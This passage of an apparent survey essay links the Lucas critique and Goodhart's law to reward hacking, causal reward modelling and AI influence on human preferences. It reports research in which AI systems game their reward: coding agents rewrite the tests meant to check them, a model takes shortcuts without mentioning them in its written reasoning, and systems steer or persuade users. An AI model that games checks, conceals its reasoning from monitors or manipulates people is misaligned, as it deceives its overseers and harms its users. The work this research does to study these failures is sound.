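Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly enough, given certain conditions on the loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can be the worst one available. Its example is abstract, but the same formula could describe a website deciding how much to cover a sport. Readers' interest is 0.75 times the amount of coverage $m$. The site's revenue is that interest times coverage, and its costs are $m^2/2$.

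If the site treats interest as given, it does best by setting coverage equal to interest. Starting from coverage of 4, it measures interest of 3 and cuts coverage to 3, then measures 2.25 and cuts again. It ends up with almost no coverage or profit. If it had stayed at 4, it would have earned 12 and spent 8. Retraining converged, but to the least profitable choice, because it ignored the effect of coverage on interest.

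A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data its deployment induces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because the developer has to compare it with every other model on the data each would induce. Each deployment shows the value of $D$ for only the model deployed.

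Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic suggest estimating $D$ from several deployments and then choosing the model that would be best if the estimate were right. In the first example, predictions of 0 and 10 led to averages of 10 and −2. A developer who knows the response is linear can calculate that $\varepsilon = -1.2$ and go straight to 4.55.

Records from a single model may not be enough to show how its predictions affect people. If a website calculates its prediction from a viewer's age by the same smooth formula every time, it can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of age. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several ways around this, including adding some randomness to the predictions. But the people in the data may respond differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider the worst case, in which an app's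 existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from the world.

### Is an accurate forecast always possible?

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to Morgenstern's question, which he considers central to the Lucas critique. The 1954 papers showed that self-consistent forecasts exist but not how to find them. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however those predictions influence outcomes. If predictions are calibrated, events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time. His guarantee can also hold for many groups of people at once.

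The result doesn't require people to respond smoothly, so it covers the school that helps students above a threshold. It does assume that outcomes lie within known limits, and that a prediction can change a person's outcome but not their features, the information used to make the prediction. People must also respond to the same prediction in the same way over time. The forecaster must be able to make many predictions, see the outcomes, and choose predictions partly at random.

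The method chooses each prediction to offset the errors made so far. Earlier researchers had found algorithms that do this and keep the average error small, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the prediction. Perdomo's final predictor picks at random from the prediction rules that such an algorithm used as it ran.

He gives an example that shows why randomness is necessary and how little use calibration can be. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is right. But if a forecaster picks at random between 50% and a tiny amount more, the event will happen about half the time, as predicted. The average squared error is 0.25, the same as for forecasting a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin. If the forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and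 the error would be 0.01. The calibrated forecast therefore has essentially the highest performative risk of any forecast.

This is a better answer to Morgenstern than to Lucas. It shows that a forecaster can be right about the world that results from publishing forecasts, but a government choosing between tax rules needs to know what would happen under rules it has not adopted. Macroeconomists also have too little data for the guarantee to help them. Fernández-Villaverde counted 292 quarters of data. With that many observations, an outcome between 0 and 1, and the simplest test of calibration, Perdomo's formula allows an average error of up to 0.46 at 95% confidence. The actual error would probably be smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

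### Gaming a score or earning it

Perdomo's result leaves out people who change their features to get a better prediction. Computer scientists study this behavior as strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction. Hennessy and Goodhart's corrected formula is a stable model of this kind, but the exaggeration it causes does not improve the outcome it predicts.

An institution might prefer a scoring rule that makes people better at what it measures. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response "improvement" if it raises both the score and the true quality, and "gaming" if it raises only the score. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If good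 engineers simply tend to contribute more, applicants will do extra work without becoming more skilled. The company's past records could look the same in both cases, as in the earlier example of money and spending growth.

Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement can also solve a causal inference problem. Suppose a procedure always finds such a rule if one exists and otherwise reports failure, and it is used to look for a rule that raises applicants' skill when they can freely change their contributions but nothing else. It will find one if contributions cause skill, and report failure if skill causes contributions, because no rule can then raise skill by changing contributions. The result therefore shows the direction of causation, which generally can't be determined from observational data. Repeating this for each pair of directly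 linked variables gives the direction of every link.

The proof assumes that the designer already knows which variables are directly linked, and that people can always raise the average level of an effect by changing its cause. The proof is compatible with rules that reward effects. For example, an exam mark is an effect of knowledge, but rewarding high marks makes people learn if studying is easier than cheating. The designer has to know how hard each response would be as well as what it would achieve.

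Miller, Milli and Hardt claim only that designing good incentives without causal reasoning is unlikely to succeed. The company could run an experiment, paying some randomly chosen engineers to contribute and then testing everyone's skill. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites later studies in which researchers learn from people's responses to a series of rules, or use the published rules as an outside influence, much as the tax revealed the monopolist's demand curve. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains a scoring rule and uses people's attempts to raise their scores to identify which features are causes. The behaviour that broke Goodhart's equation then becomes evidence, as long as the institution can still measure true quality afterwards.

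### Making people easier to predict

The main objection to performative prediction as a goal is that a model can become more accurate by changing people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to lower performative risk. If $n$ is the current model and $R(m, D)$ is the average loss of model $m$ on data $D$, then

$$PR(m) = R(m, D(n)) + \big[R(m, D(m)) - R(m, D(n))\big]$$

The first term falls when the new model fits the current data better, which is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the effect of moving people to a new pattern of behaviour, called steering. When the website replaces its stable prediction of 75% with the optimal 83%, its fit to the current data gets worse by 0.007, but steering changes what fans watch, which lowers the error by 0.011.

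Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training produces this kind of behaviour. In their simplest experiment, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training, which corrects only the current error, did not lead models to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This often produced models that made the less accurate prediction above 0.5, because it selects models on results that include the easier next round.

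They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change users, so it doesn't measure how strong the effect is on real platforms. It does show that a developer can increase steering by changing the training method while keeping the same measure of success. The researchers also tried moving the models between separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own influence. This prevented the problem in the simple experiments but did not work well in the recommender.

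A model can also do harm while staying accurate even if its training doesn't reward it for changing people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they do not get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it better.

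Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survived six months. A model trained on these results predicts lower survival for the second group, so the hospital stops treating them, and their survival falls to 30%. Doctors often judge such a model by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. This figure rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model looks better after using it has shortened patients' lives. Retraining then corrects its prediction for the second group from 50% to 30%. The hospital continues to withhold treatment and 30% survive, as predicted, so the model is stable.

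Accuracy can also fall because using a model helps people. If doctors give preventive treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and it works, many of the predicted heart attacks will not happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that guides treatment can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it did not change outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. The theorem covers a simple case, in which doctors treated everyone or no one before the model was deployed.

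They recommend judging such a model by what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. A hospital can do this because it can count survivors. A video website has no equally clear record of whether its viewers are better off. It can count the hours they spend watching, but a recommender can also increase those hours by changing what people want to watch.

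## Do AI training objectives fail for the reason Lucas gave, and can causal modelling repair them?

Hours of viewing are a crude proxy for whether viewers are better off. The developers of language models usually build a more refined one from human ratings. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

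$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. Equal scores imply an even split, and a lead of 1 point implies that 73% of raters will choose A. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

The ratings correspond to the past data in the practice Lucas criticised, the reward model corresponds to the fitted relation, and training against the model's scores corresponds to the policy that exploits the relation. When scores keep rising while the answers get worse, researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

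The outcome resembles the breakdown of the Phillips curve, but the cause may be different. The equations Lucas criticised fail because the people whose behaviour produced the data respond to the new policy. In reward training those people are the raters, and they may keep judging answers exactly as before.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures of proxies into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these categories to reward models, mostly using answer length as the example.

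Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Quality then accounts for an average of 4/(4+1), or 80%, of any difference in scores, so an answer that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better. Lucas's sellers used the same formula to decide how much of a price surprise was local. Choosing answers by their scores therefore still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only problem, quality would never fall as scores rise.

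In the extremal case, optimisation goes beyond the range of the data. Suppose an answer of $\ell$ hundred words has a quality of $4\ell - \ell^2$, and raters have seen only answers of 50 to 150 words. Within that range, the straight line $1 + 2\ell$ is always within 0.25 of the true quality, so it makes a good reward model. But the line keeps rising, so training against it makes answers ever longer. At 400 words the line gives a score of 9, while the true quality is 0, lower than at any length the raters saw.

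A causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but intervening on the proxy breaks the correlation. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model can therefore learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the money. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists modern equivalents, including coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

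Only the adversarial variant always involves someone who responds. The banks that moved deposits out of the official money supply are an example. Lucas's households are harder to classify, because they change their spending without caring about anybody's proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest example to the households is a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but builds so many that the wind slows down, which makes the model wrong.

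### Over-optimisation with nobody responding

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in an experiment that ruled out any response by raters. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

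They did this both by ordinary reinforcement learning and by a method called best-of-$n$, in which the language model wrote $n$ answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the highest score from the small reward model. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

The best-of-$n$ result is the clearest evidence that this problem differs from the one Lucas described. The gold model and the language model were both fixed, and searching through more answers was enough to find ones that the small reward model had scored incorrectly.

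For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the improvement over the original model's average and $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from its usual ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they disappear. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $n$ is about 150. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives 0.66, hardly more than choosing the best of 4, which gives 0.64. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000 accurately. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula fits, with $\ln d$ in place of the second $d$.

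Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both reached their peak gold score at about the same distance from their starting points.

Developers can collect new ratings as training goes on, much as forecasters re-estimate their equations, and the experiment also suggests how much this helps. If the coefficients stay the same in every round, splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model for each adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score, so four rounds add about $1.4\,\beta d$. New ratings counteract the drift into untested answers, but they don't counteract the loss from ordinary noise.

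Gao and colleagues blamed the decline mainly on extremal failure. They did not expect adversarial behaviour, because they thought their models were not capable enough for it. Their gold score is only a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

Mathematics avoids that last difficulty, because an answer is either right or wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, started with a language model that solved 53.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. After training against a standard reward model, it solved 50.1%. After training instead against InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer to the information that helps predict ratings, it solved 24.9%, although predicted rewards rose during training.

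The harm from optimizing a reward model can depend on the model's rarest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as quality plus error and calculate the average quality of answers that score above a rising threshold. In the case they call benign, quality and error are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, so average quality keeps rising with the threshold even though score and quality become almost uncorrelated among the answers above it.

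In their other example, very large errors are rare but still much more common than very high quality, and the worst answers tend to have the largest errors. If quality averages 1, one version of their formula implies that answers scoring above 20 have an average quality of about 0.0025. Checking a reward model on typical answers would reveal almost nothing about this danger.

### When the observed system does respond

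The comparison with Lucas can still hold if the trained model counts as the party that responds. The model is then more like a bank facing a limit on deposits than a household forecasting its income, because training pushes it directly towards whatever raises the measure. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, while the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty made the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing.

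The evaluator can change too. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes training in which developers keep updating both the language model and the model that judges it. The two adapt to each other, and this can make their shared blind spots permanent instead of removing them. Human raters' preferences may also change as they use AI systems.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two situations. In ordinary training, the objective function stays fixed while the optimiser searches, and the trouble is that it differs from the one the developer had in mind. If the model changes its surroundings, the objective function itself changes during the search. Only this second situation resembles Lucas's problem, and much of the measured reward hacking belongs to the first. Haavelmo's driver, who recorded top speeds on a flat road and then drove up a mountain,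 would be a closer comparison for that reward hacking than Lucas's households.

This may be one reason alignment researchers have made so little use of Lucas, at least in the papers discussed here. Manheim and Garrabrant mention his critique in a footnote. Gao and colleagues trace the problem to Hoskin, Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell, and leave Lucas out. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite him once, to explain what Hennessy and Goodhart were trying to do.

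The difference affects the remedy. When a reward model fails because nobody rated answers like the new ones, the developer can have the new answers rated, and the raters will apply the same standards as before. Economists can likewise gather data under a new tax, but what they learn may hold only until policy changes again.

### Removing a false cue

A causal reward model is supposed to score what makes an answer good and ignore what merely accompanies good answers, such as length, format or an agreeable tone. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a requirement called counterfactual invariance, under which an answer's score should stay the same if only its length changed. Developers can rarely test this directly, because they don't have the same answer at 50 words and at 100. The method therefore measures whether long and short answers receive similar scores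 overall.

The developer first names a factor that should not matter and sorts the rated answers into groups by that factor, for example by length. During training, a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distribution of scores differs from group to group. The quantity that training minimises is then

$$\text{error in predicting ratings} + \lambda \times \text{differences between groups}$$

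A reward model that relies on length may predict the ratings well, but the second term penalises it. If the weight $\lambda$ is large enough, the reward model has to predict the ratings from other features. The developer then trains the language model against the new scores in the usual way.

To test this, Wang and colleagues planted a false cue by putting the words "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained language models and drew 50 answers to each test question. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. With the penalty, the figure was 62.64%. A second version of the method, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected ones only with other rejected ones, lowered it to 19.78%.

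Arithmetic suggests why the second version did better. A perfect reward model would give every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, whether or not it contained the phrase. Since 80% of the answers containing the phrase are good, they would average 0.8, while the others would average 0.2. The first version would penalise this difference even though every score is correct. Among the preferred answers alone, both groups would average 1, so there would be no penalty.

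But the second version isn't always the right choice. Suppose instead that length has nothing to do with quality and raters just like long answers. A perfect reward model then gives long and short answers the same average score, so the first version doesn't penalise it. But among the preferred answers, the short ones are better on average because their length didn't help them get chosen, so the second version does penalise the perfect model.

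So the developer has to know why the factor goes with high ratings, and the ratings may not show why. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

Their other results are uneven, which fits this concern. They trained models to judge whether reviews were positive, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. The second version raised average accuracy from about 70% to 98% on restaurant reviews but lowered it from about 74% to 59% on film reviews, where the first version raised it to 88%.

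### Methods that do not name the false cue

A developer who has to name every irrelevant factor in advance will miss some. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead identify the factors that should matter. They prompt a language model to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance, and to rewrite existing answers so that one of these qualities gets better or worse. They then train the reward model on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better version labelled as preferred.

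The researchers also match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so a difference in length or style should not make one score higher than the other.

The rewriting is a kind of experiment, which makes this approach more promising than looking for causes in ratings alone. On RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, the new method averaged 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for a standard reward model built from the same language model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. On the safety questions, the new method scored 87.1% and the standard one 77.5%. With a different underlying model, however, the new method scored 61.7% on difficult chat questions, compared with 64.8% for RRM.

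Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, then had GPT-4 compare the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred the new method's pick in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%, with ties in the rest. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The advantage held up as selection became stronger, but 32 is far fewer than the 60,000 answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

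The rewrites are also imperfect experiments, because making an answer clearer usually changes its length, and the unrelated questions can only partly correct for this. A theorem in the paper shows that ideal rewrites let a reward model find the true causes even when there are very many false cues, provided that changing a real quality does not affect any irrelevant one. The method also depends on a language model to list what counts as quality, so any mistake in the list becomes part of the reward.

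Yang and colleagues designed their method, CausalRM, to work without either list. It splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first part only. A second predictor estimates the ratings from the other part, and training adjusts the split to make those estimates inaccurate. Another term in the training objective ensures that the two parts together still describe the whole answer.

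The table shows the share of maths problems that the language model solved after training with each reward model. GoalRM is an earlier method that improves the reward model's internal description of answers without trying to separate causes from false cues.

| Reward model used in training | Problems like those in training | Other maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
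| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM gave the best results, but GoalRM achieved most of the improvement. When the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of most preferred answers in the training data, the standard reward model's accuracy on similar conversations fell by 11.4 points, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

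CausalRM aims to separate causes from false cues, but its training has no means of telling them apart, so it is unclear why it works as well as it does. If length predicts ratings in the data, the second predictor can use it, so training will push length out of the second part and into the part that determines the score. Compression may discard some weak cues, but InfoRM also uses compression and did far worse.

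### Which structures mislead

Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model that learns without accounting for the causal structure behind its data ends up with a proxy that is misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic confounding factor, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each consists of the true goal, the proxy, the features the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables.

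In the familiar case, confounding, a third factor influences both the proxy and the goal. For example, informativeness can make answers both longer and better. If the developer can measure informativeness, comparing equally informative answers will show that length adds nothing to quality. If the developer can't measure it, the ratings are consistent with length being a cause of quality, just as the same figures for money and spending were consistent with three different structures.

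A hidden cause can also be a trait of the raters, such as their expertise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Suppose that experts ask nine in ten of these questions and prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, while other users prefer it only 30% of the time. Overall, raters will prefer the technical answer 75% of the time. A model trained on their ratings will give jargon to everyone who asks such a question, including the non-experts, who mostly want plainer answers.

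According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a developer can read the ratings causally only if nothing hidden influences both which answers people see and which they prefer. The data must also contain every relevant combination of features. For example, if questions about work always get formal answers, nobody can separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the tone, however many ratings there are.

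Many companies let people rate answers to their own questions, which can easily violate the first condition. Assigning questions to raters at random would fix that, although tastes would still differ between groups. To meet the second condition, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying particular features of the answers. Companies that train language models can do this much more cheaply than a government can try out tax systems.

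Fokoué (2026) is more confident, arguing in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that reward hacking is a failure of causal reasoning for which statisticians already have remedies. One is to average an answer's score over the values of a confounding factor, weighting each value by its frequency in the population. The factor must be known and measured, so this does not help with hidden confounders.

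His other remedy is an instrumental variable, an outside influence that affects ratings only by changing the quality of answers. He suggests assigning response templates at random, so that the format doesn't depend on the content. But a template that changes only the format does not change quality, so it can't serve as an instrument for quality. Random templates would still show how much format alone sways the raters, and a developer could then subtract that effect from the scores.

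### A real cause pushed out of range

Even a reward model that has learned a genuine cause can fail under optimisation. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, uses an old story about Soviet factories that were judged by how many nails they made. It treats the nails' economic value as determined by their number, size and strength, so more nails are worth more if size and strength stay the same. But a tonne of steel makes 100,000 nails of 10 grams or 10 million of a tenth of a gram, and a factory that is paid by the nail will make the tiny ones.

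The same can happen when a reward model correctly detects true statements in an answer and gives a point for each. Adding a true statement to a typical answer does improve it, as an experiment would confirm. But training a model to maximize this score would still produce long lists of facts that nobody asked for. Counterfactual invariance doesn't prevent this, because true statements ought to affect the score.

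Under Fokoué's theorem, a predictor based only on causal features works equally well in every environment, provided it already has the right relation between those features and the outcome over the whole range. An economist who has identified a demand curve still has to guess how it continues at prices nobody has charged, and an AI developer has to make the same kind of guess about answers nobody has rated.

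Staying close to the tested range is a more modest protection. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy has a known correlation $r$ with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference model, such as the language model before reward training. They prove that training improves the true reward by at least

$$r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - P^2}$$

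where $P$ is the gain in the proxy and $D$ measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the reference model's. Both rewards are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1 in the proxy, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if $D = 2$. If the same gain requires $D = 5$, the bound falls to −0.4, so the true reward may have gone down.

The guarantee disappears completely if the trained model does anything the reference model never did, because the correlation doesn't cover such behaviour. Leeper and Zha similarly limit central banks to modest interventions, but for a different reason. A central bank has to avoid convincing people that its rule has changed, whereas a developer has to keep the trained model to behaviour on which the reward model has been tested, even if nobody would notice a change.

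Such a restriction also rules out some of the improvements training is meant to achieve, so developers want to know how far they can safely go. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems. Gao and colleagues' formulas could predict the peak in their experiment, but fitting them required the gold score. For mathematics, developers can do something similar by checking answers as training proceeds. For medical or personal advice, the nearest equivalent is to keep asking people to rate the model's latest answers, but some bad advice looks good to raters.

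## Can human preferences serve as the fixed parameters?

Asking people to rate a model's latest answers helps only if they judge by roughly the same standards as before. Economists made a similar assumption when they responded to Lucas by estimating tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. But they were thinking of policies like taxes and interest rates, and an AI system that people talk to every day may change what they want.

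### Stable tastes as a working assumption

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They held that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

They thought the assumption couldn't be proved directly, but defended it as useful. Economists who attribute a change in behaviour to a change in tastes have no reason to look further. If they rule out that explanation, they have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and they may find one.

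To keep tastes fixed, Stigler and Becker counted as prices some things that no shop charges. In their theory, households want goods for what they can produce with them, using time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it, which Stigler and Becker explain by saying that the listener has become better at listening. Suppose an hour of the listener's time is worth \$20. If an hour produces one unit of musical enjoyment at first and two units after years of practice, the price of a unit falls from \$20 to \$10, so the listener chooses more of it with the same tastes as before. Similarly, an advertisement that convinces people that a \$2 drink is twice as refreshing halves what they think they are paying for each unit of refreshment, whether or not the claim is true.

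Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, makes the main objection. If the aim is to explain behaviour, he considers it mere semantics whether an economist attributes unobserved differences between people to their tastes or to their household technology. But the choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a policy makes people better off. The drinkers may have learned something true about the drink or acquired a craving, and the sales figures can be the same in both cases. Pollak adds that Becker later gave up stable preferences as a foundation of his approach and modelled how preferences form and change.

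The assumption is also less useful to an AI developer than it seems. Stigler and Becker hold fixed people's tastes for things like enjoyment and social distinction, which nobody can observe directly. But a developer trains on clicks and ratings, which reflect demand for particular songs or answers. Stigler and Becker agree that experience and advertising change that demand.

### Which version of the person should judge?

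Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put changing preferences into the standard mathematical description of an AI system's task. In that description, the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, meaning anything that affects how they judge the system, such as their beliefs, moods and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The total score over $H$ steps is

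$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The formula leaves open which $\theta$ should do the judging.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer and want more if a system showed him some. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob judges it by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 because he judges it as a believer. A system that shows him conspiracy theories ten times therefore scores −100 + 900 = 800. If doing nothing scores zero, converting Bob scores higher whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the person's preferences at that time.

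They also prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than is possible without it, then any system that plans far enough ahead does best by influencing the person. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to avoid it.

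In a second example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original wishes will talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him in that life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise, and each one fails in at least one example:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
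|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it acts only once, because the earlier Bob has no say |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one; Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that, and Derek still becomes a poet |
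| The person at each moment, as long as their preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, the system can do nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| One version of the person that the developer considers right | The developer has to pick the version, and serving it can still change the person into another |
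| Every version the person could become, each of which must be at least as satisfied as without the system | In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore score well.

These are toy examples, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. Better knowledge of people's preferences would not solve the problem, because the examples already assume complete knowledge of them. The mathematics also cannot show which influence is bad, because the numbers could be exactly the same if Bob's conspiracy videos were piano lessons, which he dreads at first and later loves.

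### How much do conversations change people?

Recent experiments show that a short conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions substantially, though much of the effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Randomly recruited laypeople moved agreement by 4.7 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 points more, and AI systems by 12.9 points more. Of those who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

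The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The fading partly supports Stigler and Becker, since it suggests that people drift back towards more deeply held views. But it describes what happens after one or two conversations. Suppose a person has one such conversation each month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. The shift eventually settles at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, right after each conversation, and falls to about 7 before the next.

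In both of those studies, researchers had told the AI to persuade. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preferences also changed when nobody had asked the AI to change them. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had wanted a human. In a 28-day study run with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

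Pollak's objection applies to this result because two different changes would lead to the same choice. The participants may have discovered that an AI is a better listener than they expected, which gives them a useful option they didn't know about, or they may be losing their taste for talking to people.

The evidence about moral views is weaker. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot moved participants' moral judgements in the direction it argued for, and that the difference from a neutral chatbot remained two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result is barely significant (p = 0.043) with two outliers removed.

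These experiments are about conversation. Their numbers don't carry over to recommendation feeds, which influence people mainly by choosing what they see.

### Removing the incentive to change people

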